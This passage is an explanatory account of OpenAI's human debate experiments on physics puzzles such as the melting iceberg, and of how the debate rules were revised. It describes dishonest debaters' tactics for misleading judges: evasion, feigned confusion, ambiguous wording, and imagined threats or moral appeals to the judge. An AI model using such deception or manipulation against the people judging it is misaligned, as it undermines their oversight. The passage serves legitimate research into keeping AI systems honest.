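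The player expected disputes over inferences to be common in serious uses of debate. Two advisers might agree on how a drug affects cells but disagree on whether it lengthens or shortens life. A judge might need nearly as much expertise as the advisers to decide between them. The liar could also offer five separate reasons to think the animal is a dog when the honest debater can disprove only one. Irving and colleagues meant to prevent this with a rule that a debater loses if a single flaw is exposed, but the rule helps only if the judge can recognise the flaw.

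### Exact colours and better-informed judges

A reader who replied to the player proposed that debaters give exact colour values instead of words such as "light grey". The judge would rule against anyone who relied on subjective impressions. This deals with small lies about colour, since a value that is wrong by even one unit is provably false. It also deals with the altered photo, because the honest debater can reveal any pixel the liar has changed.

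The reader added that listing many pixel values would help the honest debater win more often, even if the list didn't prove the other side was lying, and that training would then favour honesty. The player agreed that the honest side would be sure to win if both debaters described the entire photo and each chose one pixel from the other's description to check. But even a 200-by-200-pixel photo has 40,000 pixels. The judge has little time, and may still not know what the photo shows if they can't interpret the numbers. Exact values also don't settle the dispute over the pupil, because both sides can accept that a pixel is #404040 and disagree about what it belongs to.

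The reader suggested that when an inference is disputed, the honest debater could teach the judge, for example by pointing to a passage in a textbook. A reliable book on coat colours would have settled the tortoiseshell case. The photo game didn't provide one, but its designers could add such a source, as Irving and Askell did when they let debaters quote Wikipedia in a trial on quantum computing. A book would not help with the black cat, because no book describes that particular cat's chest. The reader accepted that teaching the judge would sometimes be impossible and was not sure what to do then.

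Irving and colleagues had already considered judges who don't understand the subject. They imagine a debate about a very long mathematical proof, in which Alice claims to have found the first mistake. Bob shows that the disputed step follows from three statements she accepts. The judge may not know what the technical terms mean, but can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't then reject an earlier statement, because she has already said the first mistake is in the disputed step.

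This works because mathematical inferences follow fixed rules. Irving and colleagues concede that people often reason with concepts they can't formalise, and that debates about such concepts are difficult. For example, most people can recognise a nose, but few could write rules that would let someone else recognise one from a list of pixel colours.

Telling a cat from a dog may also depend on many weak clues, such as the ears, the fur and the shape of the face. Irving and colleagues suggested handling weak evidence by letting opponents attack only overconfident claims. In an online discussion of their paper, a commenter objected that even a well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about some points, and the opponent can pick out the worst one. The honest debater would then have to show that she had reasoned as well as she could in the time available, and the judge would need a standard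 for deciding whether she had. A co-author was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could prevent such cherry-picking. Irving replied that he, too, was dissatisfied with the current picture of near-optimal debates, and that improving it would take a lot of thought and experiment. He suggested starting with debates of two to four statements, like the holiday example but with more realistic counterarguments.

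## People debate physics problems in free text

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team ran debates on hard physics problems. Its main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, and it hired contractors to take part. A judge of these debates can read everything the debaters can read and still not know whom to believe, whereas the judge in the photo game knew what cats and dogs look like and lacked only the picture.

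The work followed from the call for human experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Barnes and colleagues framed the problem generally, as how someone who doesn't know a subject can get correct and useful answers from people who do. They argue that if no set of rules rewards human experts for being honest, it will probably also be hard to train honesty into machines that know more than any person. Rules that did work for human experts could be used to train machines.

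The researchers ran debates under one set of rules. If the dishonest debater kept winning, they tried to state exactly why, then changed the rules and started again. Once a set of rules held up, they planned to try to break it with more debates, harder questions and perhaps a bounty for anyone who succeeded. They had not reached that stage by the end of 2019, because the failures were still easy to find.

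### Choosing the questions

The team first tried other material, including questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in short quotations, a setup similar to the photo game but with words in place of pixels. The researchers then settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book by L. C. Epstein of short, tricky problems on subjects from mechanics to relativity. The problems require a careful grasp of physical concepts but little calculation. The researchers chose them partly because these concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. That makes the debates harder, but Barnes and colleagues thought debate would eventually have to work for such concepts.

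They wanted a question to meet six conditions:

1. Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right.
2. The experimenters can understand the problem fairly well.
3. No simple argument settles it at once.
4. It needs little formal mathematics.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only because someone has observed what happens.
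6. Anyone who understands the problem can see that one answer is clearly right.

The experimenters needed to understand the problem well enough to follow which claims in a debate were false and how the parts of each argument supported one another. This conflicted with the need for a problem that baffled smart judges, though the experimenters could study the answer for as long as they liked. The team limited the mathematics because it was confident that debate would work there anyway. It was more interested in looser reasoning, and in problems that require combining several strands of it.

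A question about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs, failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation for that behaviour. Videos show beyond doubt what a slinky does, but an honest debater could only have told the judge that it happens, not why. Barnes and colleagues don't expect or require debate to work on such questions.

Other questions looked promising until the team tried to argue for the wrong answer and noticed that the problem left something out, so that a reasonable reading supported a different answer. The researchers hoped to fix most of these by rewording them. They were generally looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because the cause of a failure is easier to see on an easy question.

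### The melting iceberg

In one of the questions, an ice cube, or iceberg, with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same?

The water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside water that weighs as much as the object does. If the ice weighs 900 grams, it pushes aside 900 grams of water, and when it melts it turns into 900 grams of water, which exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. The bubble makes the ice bigger, so it floats higher, but the volume under water doesn't change.

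neorich, in *Icebergs in Baths*, a thread on a physics forum, gives the book's fuller version, with three baths full to the brim. The first berg contains an air bubble, the second a pocket of unfrozen water and the third an iron railway spike. The book explains the air bubble by asking the reader to imagine moving it to the top of the berg. The weight stays the same, so the berg pushes aside as much water as before. Popping the bubble changes nothing either, and what remains is an ordinary lump of ice. The berg with unfrozen water also leaves the level where it was. The spike makes the level fall. While the ice holds it up, a spike weighing 790 grams pushes aside 790 millilitres of water, but once it lies on the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume, about 100 millilitres.

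The problem suited the team because people who enjoy physics enough to discuss it on a forum can get it wrong, but can also come to see that one answer is right. In the thread, neorich had the book's answer and its explanation and still believed that the level in the first bath would drop. Another contributor started to write that the level in the third bath should stay the same, then saw the mistake in mid-sentence.

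### The first design

The early debates had almost no structure. The debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was how often judges chose the right answer before reading anything. The harder one was how often they chose it after reading a single explanation arguing for either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

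The harder baseline is a form of consultancy, which OpenAI's digit experiment did not include as a comparison. Barnes and colleagues report no results for either baseline, so the benefit of having an opponent remained as uncertain for physics as for digits.

The team gave up the plan partly because of the judges. Mechanical Turk workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and even those screened for ability gave poor data. The researchers also suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters, not just read what they wrote. In Irving and Askell's first informal trial, a judge misunderstood the question and the honest debater never found out.

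The researchers then brought in better judges and let them join the debates, where they could ask about anything they hadn't followed. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. This is the most informative result of the early work because the failures can't be blamed on judges who were careless, rushed or unable to ask questions.

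It is unclear how much the debaters' own skill affected the results. An honest debater who explains physics badly can lose even under good rules, and Irving and Askell had warned that debaters need training before their results mean much. Barnes and colleagues blamed the format because they could see how dishonest debaters avoided defeat. In theory, the honest debater forces attention onto the flawed part of the other side's argument, but in these debates the dishonest debater could often direct attention elsewhere.

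### A target of 90 per cent

The team replaced its statistical plan with a fixed goal. Judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. That limit was a sixth of the time that the team's best judges had spent without success. The researchers also wanted both themselves and the participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

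They set such a high bar because debate is meant for training, which would reward whatever wins, so honesty needs a systematic advantage. Suppose an experiment finds that judges are right 60% of the time after one explanation and 70% after a debate. The difference may be real, but the dishonest side still wins three debates in ten, and a system in training would learn to produce more debates like those three.

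In theory, an honest debater only has to win more than half the time, not 90%, but must do so against *every* dishonest strategy. A bare majority against a few amateur liars would leave no margin for more skilled ones.

The fixed target was also much quicker to test. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70% with the usual statistical confidence takes roughly 350 judgements in each condition. But if the true accuracy were 90%, only about one in 80 sets of ten debates would have four or more wrong verdicts, so the researchers could decide to revise the rules after just a few failures.

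With the baselines dropped, the 90% accuracy target was meaningful only if judges couldn't answer the problems unaided. The researchers also couldn't tell how far an unsuccessful set of rules fell short, or whether it was better than no debate.

Neither of the write-ups from this period gives a table of win rates or the total number of debates, and Barnes gave no figures when she talked to Filan in 2021. She said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models, watching what happened when they played to win, and then changing the rules to favour honesty. Phrases such as "didn't work reliably" therefore reflect the judgement of the people running the debates. Some of them had proposed debate themselves, so any bias would more likely have led them to overlook failures than to invent them. The descriptions of how the dishonest side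 won are more useful than any claim about how often it won.

### Getting out of the question

Suppose the dishonest debater in the iceberg problem argues that the water level falls because the bubble takes up room below the surface, and water has to fill that hole when the ice melts and the air escapes. The honest debater sees the flaw and asks whether the bubble changes how much of the iceberg's volume is under water. If the dishonest debater says no, there is no extra hole to fill. If the dishonest debater says yes, they have to explain how an iceberg of the same weight can displace a different amount of water.

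The dishonest debater's simplest way to avoid a question is to ignore it and describe the escaping air again in different words, perhaps adding a vivid comparison. After several messages from each side, the judge can't easily remember which questions are still open. Barnes and colleagues say the debates often looked like two people repeating versions of their most compelling point rather than closing in on a disagreement.

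A debater can also pretend not to understand. In a real exchange about the iceberg, the honest debater asked the other to imagine ice that had frozen unevenly, so its density varied from place to place. The honest debater then asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting, whatever the variation. Saying yes would have come close to conceding the debate, because an air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and asked whether the berg's overall density was supposed to stay constant.

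The water level stays the same as long as the iceberg floats, whether or not its overall density changes. This reply therefore had no effect on the answer and only stalled, though it sounds like a careful person asking for a definition. A judge who could see that would hardly need the debate. Judges also can't simply punish requests for clarification, because honest debaters sometimes need to make them.

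The dishonest debater ended the same message by asking why the honest side gave the same answer for two cases, labelled A and W (presumably the bergs containing air and water), even though their densities were different. The question is fair and has a good answer, which is that each berg pushes aside its own weight of water. But giving that answer would use up much of the honest debater's next message, leave the original question unanswered, and put the honest side on the defensive. Barnes and colleagues read the counter-question as an attempt to take control of the flow of the debate.

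In the interview with Filan, Barnes mentioned two more ways a dishonest debater can respond when the honest one points to a flaw. The dishonest debater can reply that the real flaw is in the honest side's argument, or pretend that the criticism was about something else.

Filan asked whether all this was a weakness of human reading, which a sharper judge would overcome. Barnes thought closer reading wouldn't be enough. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the physics can't tell which alleged mistake is worth pursuing, however closely they read. The debaters do know, but in free text the honest one can't force the debate to focus on that mistake. The team's next formats addressed this by splitting a debate into rounds of claims and objections.

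A debater can stray even further from the subject. Barnes described a tactic from policy debate, a competitive format for American students, in which a team argues that the judges have a moral duty to vote for it. In her example, the team said that its answer would make policy debate seem more fun and engaging, which would benefit students. She and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had also imagined a debater who tells the judge that they will suffer horribly for choosing the other side. OpenAI assumed in its experiments that judges would follow their instructions, so it didn't test whether debaters could persuade them not to. Barnes suggested having monitors watch for suspicious persuasion and banning some kinds of argument, such as political appeals.

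### True claims in a misleading framework

An evasive debater still makes a false statement somewhere, which the honest debater can attack. Sometimes the dishonest debater instead broke the problem down in the wrong way and made individually true claims about each part. These claims led to the wrong answer only because of the faulty breakdown.

neorich's reason for thinking that the water level falls has this shape, although neorich was sincere. Air has weight, so the berg weighs as much as its ice and its trapped air together. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so some of that water is there because of the air. When the ice melts, the ice becomes water but the air drifts off. The bath therefore gets back less water than the berg was pushing aside, and the level drops.

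Most people who remember some physics would accept each step. The mistake is to count the air inside the berg and leave out the air around it, which also holds the berg up a little. A berg with a bubble rides higher than one without, so it pushes aside more of the surrounding air, and that extra air weighs exactly as much as the air in the bubble. In symbols, let m be the mass of the ice and I its volume, B the volume of the bubble, S the volume under water, and a and w the densities of air and water. Then

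m + aB = wS + a(I + B − S)

The left side is the mass of the berg with its trapped air, and the right side is the mass of the water and air it displaces. The term aB appears on both sides and cancels, so the bubble has no effect on S. If the bubble held compressed air, it would weigh more than the air it displaced and neorich would be right, though the drop would be tiny.

The honest debater would have to explain the buoyancy of air to a judge who had easily followed four plausible steps. The objection would sound like a quibble, and the judge would still be thinking in terms of weights gained and lost. Barnes and colleagues found that the debater who set the framework tended to have the advantage. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater made a compelling positive case and the honest one could only criticize it than when the honest debater made the positive case.

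This led them to worry about other imbalances between the two sides. Hubinger pointed out that policy debaters already know that attacking and defending are unequal tasks. Speaking first or last might also matter, as it had in the image experiments, where programs revealed pixels. The team concluded that both debaters should have to make a positive case and that neither should go first.

OpenAI also tried more formal styles of argument, and precommitment, which had helped a lot in the digit experiment. A program that had claimed a 9 couldn't switch to a 7 later, but dishonest human debaters often changed what they meant by a sentence, such as one about an iceberg, after committing to it.

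### Finding suitable judges

In 2020 the team went back to paid online judges, recruiting them through Positly, a service that finds participants for studies. These judges' verdicts were poor too. Barnes and Christiano thought that inattention and weak critical reasoning were at least partly to blame, and they introduced a short screening test that included a quiz of physics problems much easier than the ones in the debates. To qualify, a judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one of the physics problems *wrong*.

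The test picks out people who can follow an argument but don't already know the subject. A judge who can't reason carefully may get a debate wrong for reasons unrelated to the rules, and one who knows the physics may not need the debate to get it right. Someone who misses an easy problem will probably be baffled by the hard one. Results from judges screened this way wouldn't apply to people in general, but a company using debate could choose its judges the same way. Barnes and Christiano don't report how much the screening improved the verdicts.

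### Settling what the question means

The physics problems also caused trouble because some had more than one reasonable reading, which left debaters unsure which answer was right or what they could assume. The iceberg problem, for example, doesn't specify fresh water. Ice made from fresh water raises the level slightly when it melts in salt water, because salt water is denser and the floating ice pushes aside less of it. A dishonest debater could base a whole case on this ambiguity. Barnes and Christiano thought arguments over such readings were mostly a by-product of their setup, and doubted that even a long problem statement would remove every ambiguity.

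Barnes and Christiano gave the debaters a "question-definer", a person who rules on what the problem means. The definer sees only the debaters' questions about the wording, not the debate. The definer may read other problems from the same set to learn what simplifications their author usually makes, but may not read the answer to the problem being debated. The definer should also know no more physics than a judge. Barnes and Christiano don't explain this condition, but presumably it keeps an expert from giving away the answer in a clarification.

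The definer can rule that the water is fresh and the trapped air is at ordinary pressure. But these rulings settle only the meaning of the original problem, and debaters can still be vague about the terms in their own arguments. The team developed a separate rule, cross-examination, to address that vagueness.

Outside an experiment, the person who asks the question would have to act as the definer. Replying to a reader of the first write-up, Barnes said the question at the top of a debate would have to mean whatever the person asking it would say it meant. She wasn't sure whether that meaning could include things the person didn't yet know.

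Another reader objected that some questions have no right answer. People who argue about whether viruses are alive may agree on every fact about viruses, in which case it makes sense to drop the question. The reader added that dropping the question doesn't help someone who must choose between two actions, even though "right" may be just as vague there.

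## Debates split into claims and objections

In a free-text debate, a debater can leave an objection unanswered. Under the structured format that OpenAI's team developed in late 2019, each debater breaks their case into a few short claims and objects to some of the opponent's claims. The debate then moves to one disputed objection and drops everything else. This repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

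Barnes and colleagues wanted every false claim to be a serious risk for the debater who makes it. If the honest debater can always bring the debate to the flawed part of an argument, the dishonest debater can lose by making a single claim that looks clearly false on close inspection. Arguing for a wrong answer is much harder when every claim has to pass that inspection. Barnes told Filan that she once thought debate was unpromising because political debate is so dismal. She changed her mind partly because, as far as she could see, people had never tried very hard to design debating rules that favour the truth.

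### One round under the February 2020 rules

A round has five steps. At the start, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. If the debate ends there, the judge decides whether the claim and objection together are more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each gives two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can be at most 250 characters long, or about 40 words.
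2. Both then object to the other's argument, again at the same time. They may attack single claims or the way the claims fit together, and can raise as many objections as fit into another 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument. By challenging an objection, a debater agrees to stake the whole debate on it.
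4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. If there are no challenged objections, or the debate has reached its depth limit (a maximum number of rounds), the judge decides who won the last round.

The judge receives the text of every round but should focus on the last, using earlier rounds only to understand what the claims in the last one mean. To save space, debaters can number a piece of text and refer to it by number, and the judge can trust that the number refers to exactly that text. A debater may also question an earlier copy of the opponent instead of making an argument.

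These rules prevent several evasions that worked in free-text debates. If the honest debater in the iceberg problem objects that the bubble doesn't change how much water the berg displaces, the dishonest debater must concede or challenge the objection and can't ignore it or ask what it means. If they concede, their own argument contains a statement that defeats it, and if they challenge, the next round can be only about that statement. They also can't use up the honest debater's turn with a counter-question, because both write at once and each has a separate allowance.

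The judge has little to read because the two arguments and two sets of objections in each round come to about 1,000 characters, so five rounds take roughly 850 words. If each claim needed four more to support it, the full case would have 1,024 claims at the fifth level alone. A debate follows only one path through the case, so it is also easy to stage with people and needs just two debaters and a judge. Barnes told Filan that a related method, which gives each part of a question to a different person who can't see the rest, would need 30 people for a question with 30 parts.

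### Why both sides build and attack

The honest debater had seemed to do worse in free text when limited to criticism, so the structured rules give both debaters the same tasks. The honest debater always presents a positive case, and the dishonest debater can't just cast doubt on it without offering an alternative.

The debaters write at the same time so that neither can tailor an argument to what the other has just said, which the second player could do in the digit experiment.

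Only one challenged objection can become the subject of the next round, and in February 2020 Barnes and colleagues had not settled how to choose it. In the meantime, they let the dishonest debater choose, to be conservative, since an honest debater who wins under that rule should also win under a more even-handed one. The honest debater has to be able to defend every claim and objection they make, because the dishonest debater can pick whichever is hardest to explain.

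This rule makes a win by the honest debater more convincing but a loss harder to interpret, because the liar can lead the judge to a true but confusing part of the honest debater's case. A loss may then be due to the selection rule rather than to recursion itself. The rule also works only in an experiment, because in real training nobody knows which debater is lying. In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano suggested letting each debater propose a dispute and choosing between the two at random.

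### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the format with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. A judge could answer this question unaided, so the example explains the rules without testing them.

The dishonest debater now has to support the number nine with smaller claims, and says there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second claim is correct, so the honest debater accepts it and objects that there are only four primes up to 10. The dishonest debater challenges this objection, which becomes the subject of the next round.

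The dishonest debater needs three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10" to get a total of five up to 10. The first count is right, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime. The second is right only if "between" includes 5, because the only other prime in the range is 7.

The honest debater uses the rule that allows questions to an earlier copy of the opponent to ask what "between" means. The copy answers that the range covers numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime. In the last round, the judge checks five numbers to choose between "two primes between 5 and 10" and "only one". Only 7 is prime, so the honest debater wins.

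If the dishonest debater had included 5 in the upper range, both smaller claims would have been true, but together they would have counted 5 twice and so would not have shown that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater could then have objected to the structure of the argument instead of to either count.

### The assumption that one debater is honest

The judge in this example never checks the primes from 11 to 20. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads anyone, so whatever both debaters accept must be true. For the same reason, a debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that they have lied. Looking for such evidence can be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

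The instructions for the last round go further and say that exactly one player is trying to be helpful and truthful. This was true in the experiments, where one person played the honest role and another the dishonest one, but in training both debaters might be honest, or neither might be.

Barnes and colleagues argue that the assumption can be false without affecting the best way to play. If the judge sides with an honest debater over a dishonest one more than half the time, whatever the dishonest one does, then honest play wins half its debates against itself and more than half against any dishonest strategy, so no dishonest strategy can be optimal.

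Occasional lying doesn't help either. If honest play beats the best available lie 60% of the time, a debater who lies in a fifth of their debates against an honest opponent wins 50% of the debates they argue honestly and 40% of the ones in which they lie, or 48% overall. How the judge decides between two liars doesn't matter, because neither debater would lie under optimal play.

Barnes told Filan that debate first interested her because this condition is modest. She thought that if people don't even slightly favour the truth when two equally matched debaters argue before them, the outlook is bad in general.

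Early in training, however, debaters are far from optimal play, and both will probably mislead the judge some of the time. Barnes and colleagues worry that a judge who reliably prefers complete honesty to dishonesty may not reliably prefer a debater who lies a little to one who lies a lot. If so, a program gets no reward for lying less and may never discover the fully honest strategy that would win. The judge is also told that one debater is honest, which could make this worse, because catching one debater lying would then imply that the other is honest.

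A reader who replied to the write-up thought that such a reward might exist. If many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. For example, if one debater tells a detectable lie in 10% of rounds and the other in 20%, the second will tell one first in about 69% of debates, excluding ties. But the reader noted that this depends on how judges treat lies about minor points, because a debater caught in one will argue that it is irrelevant. OpenAI's experiments couldn't settle the question because OpenAI assigned each person to be honest or dishonest from the start.

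The instructions also cover debates that end early because the debaters conceded every objection. In that case, the judge should assume that each objection is one the judge would probably have accepted after a debate, and that no other claim has an obvious objection the judge would probably accept.

Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that these instructions were wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater will challenge the objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding. If they would win 88% of the time after conceding and 80% after challenging, they concede. The judge then treats the objection as probably valid, although the judge would have rejected it 80% of the time after a debate. What the judge should infer from a concession depends on how debaters decide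 what to concede, which in turn depends on what they expect the judge to infer. The team had no solution to this problem as of February 2020.

### Repairs to the rules during 2020

Dishonest debaters found ways to exploit the structured format too, and by December the team had added rules to stop them. Barnes and Christiano explain the purpose of each rule but don't give figures for how well it worked.

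Dishonest debaters could already mislead by making several true claims that together suggested a false conclusion. Recursion made this harder to answer, because the honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute and none of them was false. The February rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure. The later rules add a question to every round about which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The debaters can make this question the subject of the next round.

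For example, one iceberg argument is based on the weight of the trapped air. The honest debater can accept that air has weight and that a floating berg displaces its own weight, then move the debate to the added question of whether those facts imply a lower water level. The honest debater then has the full next round to explain that the argument leaves out the air around the berg.

Another problem was that debaters could argue about whether a claim counted as true. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence isn't true, but calling it false seems to suggest that France has a king with hair. The later rules avoid this by asking which answer to a question is better. Each debater supports their case with smaller questions and answers, and the opponent can propose a different answer to any of them. If the question is whether the King of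 France is bald, "France has no king" is clearly a better answer than yes or no. "The level stays the same" can also be the best answer to the iceberg problem, even if a little water evaporates.

The debaters can also defend any two answers, not just a claim and its denial. When a reader of the first write-up suggested this, Barnes replied that the rules already allowed it.

Letting chance decide who chose the next dispute gave the dishonest debater another way to stall. Whenever it was their turn to choose, they could repeat an earlier question, so the debate might never reach a claim the judge could check. If reaching such a claim took five steps in a row, a coin toss decided who chose each step, and the dishonest debater always went back to the beginning, the debate would last 62 rounds on average. A depth limit would end it sooner but might leave the judge with the same large question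 as at the start.

The team's solution was to deduct points for recursion. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next dispute, and if both will, one of them is picked at random. An honest debater whose opponent keeps repeating a question can refuse to give up points and let the opponent lose them on every repetition. But the deduction has to be small enough that an honest debater can still follow a long argument down to its flaw without losing too many points.

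### Scoring probabilities

Some honest answers are probabilities, and a judge who just picks the better-looking answer rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time, so a program trained to win as many debates as possible would learn to exaggerate.

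Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. They informally describe the score as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. One such rule, the logarithmic score, gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. The table applies it to the example using natural logarithms, so the scores are in nats.

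| Outcome | Probability | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 |

Exaggerating raises a debater's score by 0.02 nats when the claim is true and lowers it by 5.3 when it is false. The honest debater scores 0.086 nats more on average, despite having the worse score 98% of the time. Training therefore has to reward the average score instead of the number of wins. Overconfidence then lowers a debater's average reward even if the opponent doesn't attack it.

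In many debates nobody can observe the outcome, so presumably the judge's verdict has to be used instead. The judge's mistakes then affect how much confidence a debater should state. If the judge is wrong one time in fifty, a debater who is justifiably 99.99% sure of a claim gets the best average score by saying about 98%.

Giving a separate probability for each claim can also misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true, and that the honest debater's answer is therefore wrong. The honest debater is confident of the answer for other reasons, so they know that A and B can't both be true, but they don't know which is false. If they give each claim a 50% chance and the judge treats the two as independent, they seem to admit a 25% chance that both are true and their answer is wrong.

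Under the later rules, when one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each one assuming the questioner's own earlier answers were right. The honest debater can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true, which matches their belief that there is zero probability of both being true. In practice they should say slightly more than zero, because the logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for ruling out something that turns out to be true. They can now say that the argument fails without knowing which step is wrong, though they still have to convince the judge.

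### The call for outside testers

On 19 August 2020, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people to play the dishonest debater and try to beat honest debaters trained by OpenAI. The team had planned to have reliable rules before running such tests, so the call suggests that the team thought it was close to having them. Barnes expected the debater who started with the better answer to win, provided they understood why it was better and had practised the honest strategy a bit.

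Barnes was looking for people who were good at physics, very good at argument and deception, and convinced that some dishonest strategy should win. They would play to win in the debates but cooperate to work out the rules of the experiment. She later added a request for people to train as honest debaters. OpenAI offered $30 an hour and ideally wanted at least five hours a week for two months or more.

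The questions were mostly harder problems from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, along with some probability and statistics puzzles. Judges selected through Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes planned a small pilot first because she expected to find faults in the experiment unrelated to the debate rules. If the rules still seemed sound after the team fixed those faults, it would probably bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

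OpenAI published no separate results from the call. In December, Barnes and Christiano thanked several paid contractors and four people who had taken part in many debates, but didn't say whether any of them had answered the call and didn't mention prizes. They also reported a serious weakness in the rules, which was that a dishonest debater could often make an argument too large for either side to find its error.

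## Cross-examination as an answer to ambiguous claims

The structured format made objections hard to ignore, but it also made vague wording more useful to a dishonest debater. Claims had to be very short, and each new round dropped most of the argument around them, so a debater could use a phrase to mean one thing in one round and something else in the next. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a statement, before it knew what would come later.

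### One phrase with several meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. X is ambiguous, with one reading that is true but doesn't imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the dishonest one defends the true reading. If the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y, the dishonest one defends the reading that implies Y. Only one dispute continues to the next round, so the dishonest debater never has to defend the whole argument on a single reading. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

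In one physics debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The water level in fact stays the same, but the argument is hard to refute because "the iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice and its air bubble.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and encloses 200 millilitres of air, all below the waterline. Ignoring the weight of the air, the berg displaces 900 millilitres of water, 700 by the ice and 200 by the bubble. If the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 millilitres of it are below the surface. The ice now displaces 200 millilitres more than before, but the whole berg still displaces 900, and only the total affects the water level. The debater can defend "its displacement increases" by talking about the ice, and "so the water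 spills over" by talking about the whole berg.

"The displacement due to the iceberg" might also mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the amount of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" might or might not allow for the slight lift from the surrounding air, and the displaced air might count as well. Barnes and colleagues found that a statement about displacement could be right or wrong depending on any of these choices.

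The honest debater can try to explain the switch by saying that the opponent's argument in an earlier round required the total displacement to rise, but the opponent is now defending only a rise in the displacement of the ice. This worked only some of the time. The explanation takes up much of a 250-character limit and requires the judge to compare two rounds. Barnes told Filan that a judge who sees a phrase in one context easily settles on one reading and doesn't notice that another part of the debate depends on a different one.

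Judges can't rule against every vague debater, because honest debaters also can't be precise in the few words they have. If a phrase has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. The problem becomes serious when ruling out every other reading would take more text than the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues expected this to happen more often with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

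### Asking a copy that doesn't know what comes next

Barnes first considered having debaters list in advance every claim they might need and use only those claims. She gave up the idea because a debate can continue in an enormous number of ways, and an opponent would look for a question the list didn't cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge.

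Under the February 2020 rules, a debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument. The debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and asks a question about it. A copy of whoever wrote that text, frozen at the moment of writing, answers. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater may repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange that the debater quotes.

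A statement thus means whatever the debater would have said it meant just after making it. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent is attacking, so it can't pick the reading that suits the current dispute. The honest debater can attack the step that is false under the copy's reading or, if the copy's answers vary, show the judge two that conflict.

Repeating the question makes random answers risky. A copy that chooses evenly between two readings has a 99.8% chance of giving both at least once in ten answers. A copy that gives one reading 90% of the time still has about a 65% chance of contradicting itself. Even if it doesn't, the honest debater can quote an answer that commits the opponent to the more common reading.

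The same rule lets a dishonest debater question an honest one ten times and quote the worst answer. If an honest debater answers carelessly one time in a hundred, ten questions will produce at least one careless answer about 10% of the time. A reader of the write-up also wondered whether honest debaters might seem inconsistent because they use one symbol for different values at different points in an argument, but thought that showing the context would probably make the meaning clear.

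### The iceberg under questioning

To expose the switch in the iceberg argument, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three outcomes.

1. **The copy usually answers that it means only the ice.** The honest debater accepts that the ice displaces more water than before and attacks the conclusion. The water spills over only if the total displacement rises, which doesn't follow.
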